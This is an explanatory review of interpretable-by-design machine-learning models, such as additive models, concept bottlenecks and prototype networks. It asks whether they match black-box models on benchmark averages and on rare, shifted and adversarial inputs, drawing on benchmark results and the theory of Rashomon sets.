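# Do interpretable-by-design models match black boxes on rare, shifted and adversarial inputs?

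## What are interpretable-by-design models, and what counts as the tails?

An interpretable-by-design model is a machine-learning model whose designers have constrained its structure so that a person can read its computation, or a stated part of it, as the explanation of an answer. Machine-learning models are formulas with adjustable numbers (parameters), which a training procedure sets by fitting examples with known answers, such as past patients and whether they survived, or photographs of birds and their species. The most accurate models for images and text are neural networks with millions or billions of parameters, and nobody can follow their arithmetic from input to output. A network like this is a black box. Its designers did not build it to be readable, so anyone who wants to know why it gave an answer has to apply a separate method after training.

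### Explanations built in and explanations added later

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) contrasts interpretable models with black boxes that are explained afterwards. A common way to explain a black box is to fit a second, simpler model to its predictions and interpret that model instead. The simpler model cannot agree with the black box everywhere, because then the black box would be unnecessary. If the two agree on 90% of cases, the simpler model misdescribes the black box on the other 10%, and the user does not know which cases those are.

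A stand-in can also match a black box's predictions while using different rules. Rudin's example is a black box that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in her data, so a stand-in could reproduce the predictions fairly well with a rule about race that the black box does not contain. Such a stand-in lacks faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what the model it explains computes.

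Some after-the-fact methods give stronger evidence about a model's components. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) points to experiments in which researchers alter a component inside a trained network and watch how the output changes. But the findings are so fine-grained that they are hard to combine into an account of the whole model.

The alternative is to build the constraint into training. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, write it as an optimisation problem:

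$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{A}} \; L(f) + C \cdot P(f)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of models that obey a fixed constraint, such as being a decision tree, and $L(f)$ is the average error of model $f$ on the training examples. The penalty $P(f)$ might count the branches of the tree, and $C$ sets how much accuracy the designer will give up for a simpler model. The right constraint depends on the data, since using few columns makes a model of patient records easier to read, but using few pixels does not do the same for a model of photographs. Rudin and colleagues therefore separate fully interpretable models, whose whole calculation a person can understand, from partially interpretable ones. Gao and colleagues add a test that helps with the partial cases, which is that the readable component must be part of the computation, so that changing it changes the output.

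### Points tables, small trees and additive models

The simplest family consists of sparse linear models and small trees. A sparse linear model adds up a few weighted inputs. Rudin and colleagues reproduce a screening score for obstructive sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing stops repeatedly during sleep. A patient gets 4 points for being 60 or older, 4 for high blood pressure, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30, another 2 for an index of at least 40, and −6 for being female. Patients who score above 1 are referred for a diagnostic test. A 65-year-old woman with an index of 32 scores 4 + 2 − 6 = 0 and is not referred. If she also has high blood pressure, she scores 4 and is referred.

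A small decision tree makes a prediction by checking a few yes-or-no conditions for each case. Rudin gives an example, fitted to records from Broward County, Florida, that branches to one side only, so it reads as a list of rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three priors. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

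These models are fully transparent, but good ones are hard to find because the search for the best small tree is computationally hard and older algorithms take shortcuts. Rudin and colleagues report that on one classic test problem, the 1984 algorithm CART produced a tree with 16 end points and 69.4% test accuracy, while a newer method that optimises the whole tree found one with 9 end points and 73.2%. So when a small tree performs worse than a black box, the cause may be a poor search rather than the tree's size.

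Generalised additive models (GAMs) relax the linear form. Each column of the table gets its own curve, which may bend or jump, and the prediction is the sum of the curves. The GA2M version also includes surfaces for chosen pairs of columns:

$$g(E[y]) = b + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<k} f_{ik}(x_i, x_k)$$

Here $E[y]$ is the expected outcome, $b$ a constant, $f_i$ the curve for feature $x_i$, and $f_{ik}$ the surface for the pair $x_i$ and $x_k$. The link function $g$ converts the expected outcome to a scale on which these terms can be added. For probabilities, that scale is usually the logarithm of the odds. If the constant is −2.0 and a patient's age contributes +1.2, her blood pressure +0.3, and the pair +0.1, the total is −0.4, which converts to a risk of about 40%.

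The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GA2M that fits its curves and surfaces with boosted trees, many tiny trees that each correct the errors left by the earlier ones. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) describes the training procedure, which cycles through the features one at a time, in steps so small that the order hardly matters, and then adds the feature pairs that help. After training, each curve works as a lookup table. For example, the model looks up the contribution for a patient's age and adds it to the other contributions.

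An additive model is thus readable throughout, provided the columns mean something and there are not too many curves to look at, but it can still be wrong. In a study of health outcomes by Caruana and co-workers, which Rudin and colleagues recount, patients with asthma fared better than patients without it, probably because doctors knew asthmatics were at higher risk and gave them better care. An additive model fitted to such records shows this pattern as a negative contribution, which a doctor can spot and object to, whereas a black box could learn the same pattern without anyone noticing.

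### Concept bottlenecks and prototype networks

A single pixel carries almost no information, so raw images have nothing like the meaningful columns of a table. Interpretable designs for images therefore use a neural network to extract features and try to make the final steps of the computation readable.

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) uses an image $x$ to predict scores for named concepts $c$, then uses those scores alone to predict the answer $y$ ($x \to c \to y$). Koh, Nguyen and colleagues built two in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). One grades arthritis in knee x-rays using ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The other distinguishes 200 bird species using 112 attributes, such as wing colour. The last step of the bird model is linear, so each species gets a weighted sum of attribute scores that a birdwatcher could check. A user can also overwrite a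 concept score and see the effect on the answer. For example, if the model mistakes a flaw in the image for a bone spur, a radiologist can set that score to zero and the grade updates.

The step from $x$ to $c$ is an ordinary, opaque deep network. A reader can see that the model scored "black wing" highly and how much that score contributed to the prediction, but not what in the image produced it. In the x-ray model, even the last step was a small neural network, so a user can edit the concepts but can't see how the model combines them.

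How the two halves are trained also affects what the concept scores mean. Koh and colleagues trained the halves separately, one after the other, or jointly, with a weight $\lambda$ on predicting the concepts correctly. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the joint version becomes a black box. Even at larger values, the scores can carry leakage, which is information about the answer that the concept names don't describe. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) lists separate training among the proposed remedies.

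Many recent CBMs don't use hand-labelled concepts. Instead, they use CLIP, a network trained on images and captions from the web, to score a photograph by how closely its encoding matches the encoding of a concept's name. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (Zhang, Prasse and colleagues, 2026) reports that the opaque part of such a model has about 86 million parameters. Two of the three models it studies use 4,589 concepts each on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their outputs are still weighted sums of concept scores, but a sum with that many terms is hard to read.

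Prototype networks replace named concepts with stored cases. ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced, works as follows on a photograph of a bird:

1. An ordinary convolutional network, the standard kind for images, turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of patches, each encoded as a list of numbers.
2. The model compares every patch with every stored prototype. Each prototype is the encoding of a patch from a real training image, and there are ten per species.
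3. For each prototype it keeps the best match. With $d$ the distance between patch and prototype, the similarity is $\log\big((d^2+1)/(d^2+\epsilon)\big)$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant, so closer patches score higher.
4. A weighted sum of the similarities gives each species its score.

In Chen and colleagues' example, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 against a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 against a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. Training starts with a weight of 1 for a species' own prototypes and −0.5 for all others, then adjusts these weights. With only these two prototypes and the starting weights, the total score would be 3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447 ≈ 3.23 for the clay-coloured sparrow and 1.447 − 0.5 × 3.954 = −0.53 for the Brewer's sparrow.

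*This looks like what?* (2025) gives three reasons why researchers count this design as inherently interpretable: the last layer is a simple linear model, the decision rests on the prototypes alone, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. A reader can see which patch matched which stored patch and how much the match counted, but not why the two were similar to the model. The convolutional network may encode two patches as similar for reasons, such as texture or lighting, that the pair of pictures does not reveal.

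### Concept layers in language models

Language models can have a concept layer too. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built one into Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs. The layer sits between the transformer, the network that processes the text, and the final step that scores each candidate word or word fragment. It uses a library of more than 33,000 concepts. Each candidate's score is the sum of the concepts' contributions, so one can calculate exactly how much each concept contributed.

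Two parts of the model remain opaque. The first is the transformer, which computes the concept scores, just as the deep network does in an image CBM. The concept layer accounts for only 4% of the parameters. The second is a side channel with no named concepts, which carries whatever the listed concepts fail to capture. Gao and colleagues still count designs with such a channel as interpretable by construction, but as ones whose explanations match the computation less closely in exchange for capability.

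### Rare, shifted and adversarial inputs

A benchmark average mostly reflects ordinary inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data (in-distribution inputs). The tails are inputs that are rare in the training data, come from a different distribution, or were altered by an adversary.

Rare inputs come from the same source as the training data but seldom appear in it. If a disease affects one patient in 10,000, a set of 100,000 patient records contains about ten cases, and the model has to learn to recognize the disease from those ten.

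Adversarial inputs are inputs that someone has deliberately altered to change a model's output, such as a photograph with pixel changes too small to notice or a loan application with one figure changed slightly to cross a threshold. Random noise of the same size is an easier test, because an attacker searches for the change that causes the largest error.

Shifted, or out-of-distribution (OOD), inputs come from a different distribution than the training data, such as another hospital, a new camera or a later year. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, split this kind in two. They assume that the true rule for labelling stays the same and look at the features $z$ that do not determine the label, such as the colour of an aeroplane. Write $p$ for probabilities in training and $q$ for probabilities in testing. Diversity shift comes from the set $\mathcal{S}$ of features that occur in only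 one of the two. Correlation shift comes from the set $\mathcal{T}$ of features that occur in both but go with different labels:

$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z) - q(z)|\,dz \qquad D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y |p(y \mid z) - q(y \mid z)|\,dz$$

Both quantities run from 0 to 1. Their coloured-digit example shows the difference. Suppose there are two labels, and half the digits are red and half green. Red goes with the first label 90% of the time in training but 10% of the time in testing, and green does the opposite. Both colours occur in both sets, so $D_{\text{div}}$ is 0, but $D_{\text{cor}}$ is 0.8, and a model that relied on colour fails badly. If the test digits are all blue instead, $D_{\text{div}}$ is 1 because the training set had no blue digits, and $D_{\text{cor}}$ is 0 because no learned link has reversed.

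*Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction between diversity shift and correlation shift to tabular data. Diversity shift there means that test rows come from a region of input space with no training data, while the process that generates the data stays the same. How large the region must be to cause errors depends on how quickly the outcome varies. In the paper's illustration, the outcome rises and falls in waves across two columns. Gaps smaller than a wave do no harm because the surrounding points are enough to estimate the outcome, but the model can't reliably infer the outcome inside a connected hole about as wide as a wave. The asthma pattern may be an example of correlation shift, because the link between asthma and survival would probably reverse in a hospital that gave asthmatics no special care.

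Data can shift in ways people don't notice. Ye and colleagues measured a fair amount of correlation shift between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, a later test set that looks almost the same to the human eye. The kinds of tail also overlap. For example, patients who are rare in one hospital's records may be common at another.

### Parity and the tail gap

Parity means no meaningful difference in performance between an interpretable model and a black box trained for the same task on comparable data. Developers of additive, concept and prototype models have all reported near-parity on benchmark averages. The tail gap is the black box's score minus the interpretable model's score on tail inputs only. If a black box identifies 70% of birds correctly in foggy photographs and a CBM identifies 64%, the tail gap is 6 points. A steep drop in the CBM's accuracy from clear to foggy photographs does not by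 itself establish a gap, because the black box's accuracy may drop just as much.

Whether interpretable-by-design models can replace black boxes in the tails depends on both their accuracy and their explanations holding up there, and one can fail without the other. An additive model's explanation is the exact sum that produced its prediction, so it stays faithful on any input, even where hardly any training data shaped the curve and the prediction is worthless. A CBM's final sum is just as exact, but the score under a concept's name may have stopped tracking that concept. Zhang and colleagues show a noisy photograph of a sulphur-crested cockatoo that a person can still easily recognise but a CBM labels an American egret. The model still returns concepts that support the egret label, so a user who trusts them has little reason to check it.

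## How strong is the evidence that they match black boxes on average?

On tabular data, the best additive models perform almost as well as black boxes on many datasets, but well-tuned black boxes still beat them on most, sometimes by a lot. Whether a study reports parity depends heavily on which black box it used, how carefully the researchers tuned it, and how large a gap they counted as a tie.

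### Rudin's argument

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. She limits the claim mainly to structured data with naturally meaningful features, such as a person's age or number of past offences. She argues that once such data is properly prepared, deep networks and boosted trees often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules.

Rudin also objects to the usual test, which compares several algorithms' scores on one fixed dataset. In practice, an analyst looks at what a model has learned, corrects mistakes in the data and trains again. A readable model makes those mistakes easier to find. Rudin worked on a project to predict electrical grid failures in New York City, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data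 improved performance significantly, and the most accurate models the team found were sparse.

Rudin also cites COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict re-arrest. The short rule list for Broward County is as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of 130-item forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). But COMPAS is a weak comparator, because Rudin herself says it isn't known to be more accurate than other models. Her better evidence is that interpretable and standard machine-learning methods predicted re-arrest about equally well across many definitions and types of crime.

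In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which teams had to predict credit risk and explain their predictions. A team that included Rudin entered an additive model, which competed well and needed no separate explanation. The contest used only one dataset, so it's evidence that interpretable models can match black boxes on credit data, but not much more.

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a finding by Hand, from more than 15 years earlier, that simple models often achieve over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets. That can still leave a sizeable gap. Suppose predictive power means the reduction in errors compared with always guessing the most common answer. If guessing is wrong 40% of the time and a complex model 10% of the time, a simple model with 90% of its predictive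 power is wrong 13% of the time, which is 30% more errors than the complex model makes.

### Studies that found no strict trade-off

*GAM(e) changer or not?* (Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues, 2022) compared five kinds of GAM with four black boxes, a linear model and a decision tree on 12 datasets of 205 to 103,904 rows. On the seven classification tasks, the best GAM was never more than 0.012 below the best black box in F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and missed cases. On the five regression tasks, where the model predicts a quantity, the EBM was the most accurate GAM every time and the most accurate model of any kind twice.

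The largest regression gap was on a dataset about bicycles. The root-mean-square error (RMSE), a typical error size that gives extra weight to large misses, was 0.060 for the EBM and 0.041 for XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree model. The EBM's error was 46% larger, though Zschech and colleagues describe the scores as very close.

Their summary also uses the best GAM for each dataset, although a user has to choose one. On an airline passenger dataset, the best GAM was ExNN, whose plots the researchers found hardly interpretable when there were many features. Without ExNN, the gap on that dataset is at least as large as the one they report.

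The group's larger follow-up, *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024), compares seven GAMs with five black boxes and two classical interpretable models on 20 datasets. The earlier study mostly used default settings, but this one searched extensively for good settings, which took 68,500 model runs. Kruschel and colleagues conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability on tabular data.

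The claim that there is no strict trade-off between interpretability and accuracy is weaker than the claim that interpretable models match black boxes on average. Under a strict trade-off, a more interpretable model would always be less accurate, so a handful of datasets on which a GAM ties or wins is enough to refute it. Black boxes could still be more accurate on most of the others.

### EBMs on current benchmarks

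The most informative comparison for EBMs is *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested 16 models on 51 datasets, chosen by hand from 1,053 candidates. For most models, including the EBM, they tried a default configuration and 200 random alternatives. Some of them had developed black boxes in the comparison, but the EBM's own developers supplied its range of settings, and a few EBM runs even went over the time limit.

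TabArena ranks models by Elo rating, the system used in chess. If models $A$ and $B$ have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected probability that $A$ beats $B$ on a dataset is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

After tuning and ensembling (combining the predictions of several versions of the same model), the EBM had a rating of 1292. LightGBM, a boosted-tree model, had 1532, and RealMLP, a neural network, had 1569. By the rating formula, LightGBM should beat the EBM on about 80% of datasets, and RealMLP should beat it on about 83%.

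At default settings, however, the EBM and LightGBM had nearly equal ratings, at 1202 and 1206. Tuning and ensembling added 90 points to the EBM and 326 to LightGBM. Comparing the two at their defaults can therefore show a parity that disappears once the black box is tuned. The choice of black box also matters, since CatBoost, another boosted-tree model, was rated 1432 without tuning.

Elo ratings don't reflect the size of each win. Erickson and colleagues also calculated how much lower the best method's error was on each dataset. On average, the best method's error was 14.4% lower than the tuned and ensembled EBM's, 8.3% lower than LightGBM's and 30.6% lower than a linear model's. So the EBM is much better than a linear model, but the remaining gap is too large to say it matches the best method.

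The results also vary a lot around the average. The table below gives scores on six of the datasets after tuning and ensembling. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so higher is better. For RMSE, lower is better.

| Dataset | Measure | Linear | EBM | LightGBM | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit applicants | AUC | 0.780 | 0.787 | 0.796 | 0.796 |
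| Credit-card default | AUC | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.785 | 0.788 |
| Customer churn | AUC | 0.816 | 0.924 | 0.920 | 0.931 |
| Airline satisfaction | AUC | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Concrete strength | RMSE | 8.150 | 4.371 | 4.212 | 4.118 |
| Airfoil noise | RMSE | 4.743 | 1.935 | 1.451 | 1.074 |

The EBM scores 0.009 lower than LightGBM on both credit applicants and airline satisfaction. On credit applicants, each model's score varied by about 0.02 between test splits, so the gap is hard to distinguish from chance. On airline satisfaction, the scores hardly varied, and the EBM ranked 1.4% of pairs wrongly, almost three times as many as LightGBM's 0.5%. Both gaps would count as ties under a fixed threshold such as "within one point".

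The credit results help explain why people still disagree, years after the 2018 contest, about whether interpretability reduces accuracy. *The dual quest for interpretability and performance in credit scoring* (2025) still describes a trade-off for banks between logistic regression and more accurate black boxes such as XGBoost. On credit-card default, the linear model scores 0.745 and LightGBM 0.785, but the EBM closes nearly all of that gap. Whether this data shows a substantial trade-off therefore depends on whether "interpretable model" means logistic regression or an EBM.

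The EBM did much worse on the airfoil dataset, which concerns noise from wing sections. Its error was a third larger than LightGBM's and 80% larger than the best model's, probably because the outcome depends on several features jointly. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that GAMs lose performance where such high-order interactions dominate. As an extreme example, suppose three features are each +1 or −1, independently and equally often, and the outcome is their product. If you know only two of them, the outcome is still equally likely to be +1 or −1. A GA2M, which is limited to single features and pairs, therefore can't do better than predicting the average of zero for every row, while a decision tree that checks all three features gets every row right.

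The black boxes have also improved since 2025. The strongest are now often tabular foundation models, which are large networks trained in advance on many tables. Given a new table, they take the rows with known answers as part of their input and predict the rest without further training. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning* reproduces TabArena's leaderboard as of 10 June 2026. The foundation model TabPFN-3 had a rating of 1673 at default settings, and the tuned and ensembled EBM had 1272, so TabPFN-3 should beat the EBM on about 91% of datasets. LightGBM was 161 points ahead of the EBM, down from 240 in the original study, although a change in the pool of competing models may explain some of the drop.

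*TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that the successor to TabPFN-3 improves on it in every category of BeyondArena and ranks first overall. BeyondArena is the broader benchmark of 142 datasets that *Beyond IID* (2026) introduced. Its original 11 models included linear and logistic regression but no EBM, so those results don't directly compare an EBM with the newest black boxes.

Rudin could reply that all of these benchmarks use fixed datasets. Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that they did no feature engineering (constructing better columns from the existing ones) and that doing so could change the ranking. This limitation is fair, but an analyst who finds an error by reading an EBM can correct the data and then train a black box on it too. A test of Rudin's point would give one team a readable model and another a black box, let both revise the data, and compare the results. The grid project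 suggests that revision can matter more than the choice of algorithm, but it wasn't a controlled comparison of this kind.

### Were the interpretable models still readable?

An interpretable model's accuracy score is useful here only if a person could read the model. Schneider and Thomas, in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models*, propose three measures of this: how few features the model uses, how few interactions it has between them, and how few of the features have effects that change direction. TabArena's leaderboard lists training and prediction times but no measure like these. A GAM that used all 99 features in one of Zschech and colleagues' datasets would have 99 curves to inspect, plus any surfaces for pairs of features.

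Ensembling can make additive models harder to read. Even TabArena's default scores come from combining eight copies of a model, each trained on a different part of the data. For regression, an average of additive models is still additive, so one can average the curves and read the result. For classification, each copy usually converts its sum of curves into a probability before averaging, so the result is generally no longer a single sum of curves. The EBM that a doctor or loan officer could read is therefore likely to do a little worse than the EBM on the leaderboard.

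*Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) points out that additive models (GAMs) with similar accuracy can learn very different curves from the same data. Zschech and colleagues give an example from American census data, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. In one GAM, the contribution of age rises smoothly until about 50, dips, and then rises again after 70. The EBM's curve follows a similar course but in jagged steps, with extra peaks at particular ages. A reader might therefore look for a social explanation of a peak that doesn't appear in another model of similar accuracy.

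### Images and medicine

For images, Rudin and colleagues make a stronger claim than Rudin had earlier. They write that many methods have made vision networks much more interpretable without sacrificing accuracy, even on the hardest benchmarks, and they cite concept bottleneck and prototype networks as examples. The original papers on those two methods reported more mixed results. Koh and colleagues' concept bottleneck did about as well as an ordinary network on knee x-rays, but its error rate on birds was a few points higher. With some underlying networks, Chen and colleagues' prototype model was also a few points less accurate on birds than an ordinary classifier built on the same network. On birds, then, the interpretable models came close to black boxes but did not consistently match them.

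Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, gives a conditional defence of interpretable models in healthcare. He distinguishes a strong form of interpretability by design, which uses models such as regressions and small decision trees, from a moderate form, which builds readable components into a deep network. The studies in which machine learning first matched medical experts at diagnosis from images all used deep learning, and Grote thinks regressions and trees are unlikely to be an equal substitute where deep learning performs very well.

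He also points out that the case against the trade-off is empirical. No principle guarantees that an interpretable model will match a black box, so a new black box that clearly won on well-defined tasks could overturn the argument. Tabular foundation models come close to doing this. Their lead over EBMs on TabArena doesn't refute Rudin's claim that simple models are often just as good, but it makes it riskier to assume this for a new dataset without checking.

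Several replies are open to Rudin, some of which Grote sets out himself:

- **Her claim was narrower than the one Grote attacks.** The argument for simple models concerned structured data with meaningful features. For images, she said only that researchers can build "some forms of interpretability" into a model without losing accuracy, which is close to Grote's moderate form.
- **Better data can narrow the gap.** A team that chooses the right variables and measures them well may not need a more complex model.
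- **A complex model can be a step towards a simpler one.** Researchers can use a deep network to discover which patterns matter, then train a smaller model that keeps most of the accuracy.
- **Leads on benchmarks may not last.** Grote cites a review of medical imaging by Varoquaux and Cheplygina, which found that the scores of top models were noisy when researchers evaluated them on a different benchmark.

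Grote's main example of a successful compromise is BagNets, image classifiers that linearly combine evidence from small patches of a picture, so a user can see how each patch contributed. On ImageNet they came close to the best deep networks but did not match them.

Grote's medical case study is harder to interpret. Barnett and co-workers built a prototype-based network to judge whether lesions in mammograms were malignant. Radiologists reached an AUC of 0.91, and the model was about seven points lower. Grote describes this as close to the radiologists, but notes that it is unclear how an unconstrained deep network would compare. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether making the model interpretable reduced its accuracy, because a black box might have done no better on such a difficult task.

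If interpretable models turn out to be less accurate, Grote thinks the choice between them and black boxes may come down to values. He would rather have a model that doctors understand reasonably well and that works consistently across hospitals than one that performs spectacularly under some conditions and fails badly under others. But this assumes that the interpretable model is more consistent, which Grote presents as a potential advantage of such models. A good average can't confirm it. TabArena uses random splits and excludes shifted data, so its test rows resemble its training rows. Zschech and colleagues reported standard deviations across test splits, but these measure how much the average varies between splits, not whether a model's errors fall mainly on unusual cases.

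## Can equal averages hide a gap in the tails?

Yes. A model's accuracy on a whole test set is a weighted average of its accuracy on the tail inputs and its accuracy on the rest. If tail inputs make up a share $p$ of the test set, then

$$A = p\,A_{\text{tail}} + (1-p)\,A_{\text{rest}}$$

Write this for the black box, write it again for the interpretable model, and subtract. The gaps $G$ (black box minus interpretable model) then obey the same relation:

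$$G = p\,G_{\text{tail}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{rest}}$$

Suppose $p$ is 1%, the two models tie overall, and the interpretable model is 0.2 points better on ordinary inputs. Then $0 = 0.01 \times G_{\text{tail}} - 0.99 \times 0.2$, so the interpretable model is 19.8 points worse on tail inputs. In a test set of 10,000 cases, it gets about 20 more of the 9,900 ordinary cases right and about 20 fewer of the 100 tail cases.

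An ordinary test set contains no shifted or adversarial inputs, so $p$ is zero for them and the average puts no arithmetical limit on the tail gap.

The identity holds for any score that is an average over cases, such as accuracy or mean squared error. It does not hold for AUC, which compares pairs of cases, or for RMSE, which takes a square root.

This shows only that a hidden gap is possible. How likely it is depends on how differently two models with the same average can behave.

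### Why noisy data leave room for simple models

The theoretical case for parity rests on the Rashomon set, which is the set of all models whose average loss is within a small tolerance $\epsilon$ of the best one. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from a 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. For a class of models $\mathcal{F}$ with average training loss $\hat{L}$ and best model $\hat{f}$, the set is

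$$\hat{R}(\epsilon) = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \epsilon \}$$

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, argue that when the set of good models is large, it probably contains a simple one. A large set of good complex models is likely to include whole neighbourhoods of similar models, and simple models can often approximate complex ones closely enough to fall within each neighbourhood. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, gives the example that a big enough neighbourhood around a wiggly, high-degree polynomial will include a smoother one of lower degree. The argument also suggests trying several standard algorithms on a dataset first. If they perform about equally, it is probably worth searching for a simple model that does too.

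But why should the set be large? Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, point to randomness in the outcomes. Whether someone is arrested within two years, for example, depends partly on chance events that no column records. Their argument has four steps:

1. Noise makes the loss more variable. Take a model that is wrong on 5% of cases and flip 20% of the labels at random. Its measured error rises to 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 23%, and the variance of its loss on a single case rises from about 0.05 to 0.18.
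2. Higher variance widens the gap between performance on the training data and on new data.
3. The analyst notices this gap in validation and switches to a simpler class of models, such as shallower trees.
4. In the simpler class, a larger fraction of the models are close to the best. Semenova and colleagues confirmed this on 19 datasets.

The link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments, without tight theoretical bounds. Rudin says the effect may be weaker where the answer isn't random, as in computer vision, where chance doesn't determine whether a given photograph contains a chair. This fits the TabArena scores, where the EBM nearly matched LightGBM on credit-card default but fell well behind on predicting the sound level of an airfoil, which is a physical measurement. However, low noise doesn't guarantee a gap. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*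 (2024) notes that almost any method does well on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with little noise.

### What a place in the Rashomon set leaves open

Belonging to the Rashomon set limits only a model's average loss. If two models do equally well on ordinary inputs, a tolerance of $\epsilon$ still lets one of them have up to $\epsilon/p$ more loss in the tail, where $p$ is the tail's share of inputs. With a tolerance of one point and a tail share of 1%, that is 100 points, so the tolerance doesn't limit tail loss at all. The argument that an accurate simple model exists therefore doesn't carry over to tail accuracy.

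Noise also gives good models more room to disagree. Semenova and colleagues define pattern diversity as, roughly, the average share of cases on which two members of the set make different predictions. They prove that it can't exceed

$$2(\hat{L}(\hat{f})+\epsilon)\big(1-\hat{L}(\hat{f})-\epsilon\big)+2\epsilon$$

With a tolerance of one point, this limit is about 8% if the best model errs on 2% of cases and about 40% if it errs on 25%. Actual diversity can be lower, but it rose on most of the 12 datasets to which the researchers added label noise. A simple model is most likely to match a black box's accuracy on noisy problems, which are therefore also the problems where the two could disagree about the most cases.

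In *Rashomon Alignment*, Santos, van der Putten and colleagues (2026) measured how often models agree on real test cases and on points drawn evenly from the whole input space. In a synthetic example with two columns, two black boxes were each 94% accurate but agreed on only 45% of the space. The researchers also compared full decision trees with heavily pruned ones on 92 real datasets. On several, the two trees agreed on more than 80% of test cases but on fewer than 30% of the evenly drawn points.

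These figures probably overstate the problem. Evenly spread points include combinations that never occur, such as a four-year-old with a mortgage. The pruning rule also used the harshest available setting, which may have left some trees with only one or two leaves. The study shows that models can agree well on test data and still disagree widely elsewhere, but realistic tail inputs lie somewhere between the test data and the evenly spread points.

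### Identical training, different behaviour in the tail

Two models with the same design can behave differently in the tail. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on ordinary test data. Which model it returns may depend on an arbitrary choice, such as the random seed that sets the network's starting parameters.

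Fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained on ImageNet with different random seeds but otherwise identically, averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images also poorly predicted its accuracy on corrupted ones. Medical models showed similar instability. Ten copies of a network that detects eye disease varied more on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test set.

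The same can happen to systems that choose actions. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) describes five decision policies that behaved identically when they had five jobs to complete. When the number of jobs increased, their success rates diverged.

A tail gap between one interpretable model and one black box may be unrelated to interpretability. The difference between the scores of two randomly chosen ResNet-50 copies on pixelated images has a standard deviation of about 3.4 points (2.4 × √2). Averaging five copies of each design would reduce the standard deviation to about 1.5 points.

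### Why a constraint could help or hurt

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, treat interpretability as a restriction from a set of models $\mathcal{H}$ to a smaller set $\mathcal{H}_I$ of models that people judge interpretable. They split a trained model's error into two parts. Approximation error is the error of the best model in the set. Estimation error is the extra error that arises because a limited sample of data led training to a worse one. The cost of the constraint is then

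$$\underbrace{\big(R^*(\mathcal{H}_I) - R^*(\mathcal{H})\big)}_{\text{never negative}} + \underbrace{\big(E(\mathcal{H}_I) - E(\mathcal{H})\big)}_{\text{often negative}}$$

where $R^*$ is approximation error and $E$ is estimation error. The best model in a subset can't beat the best model in the full set, so the first term can only hurt. The second term can help, because a smaller set gives training fewer ways to fit accidents in the data. With plenty of data, estimation error is small for both sets and only the first term matters. With little data, the constraint may act as a regulariser, meaning that it improves accuracy by preventing overfitting.

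Dziugaite and colleagues analyse average error on data from the training distribution, so their result doesn't show how the models compare in the tails. Both estimation error and approximation error plausibly grow there. Rare inputs have few training examples, which makes estimation error large and favours the constrained model. They also include exceptions to the usual pattern, which increase approximation error if the constrained model can't represent them.

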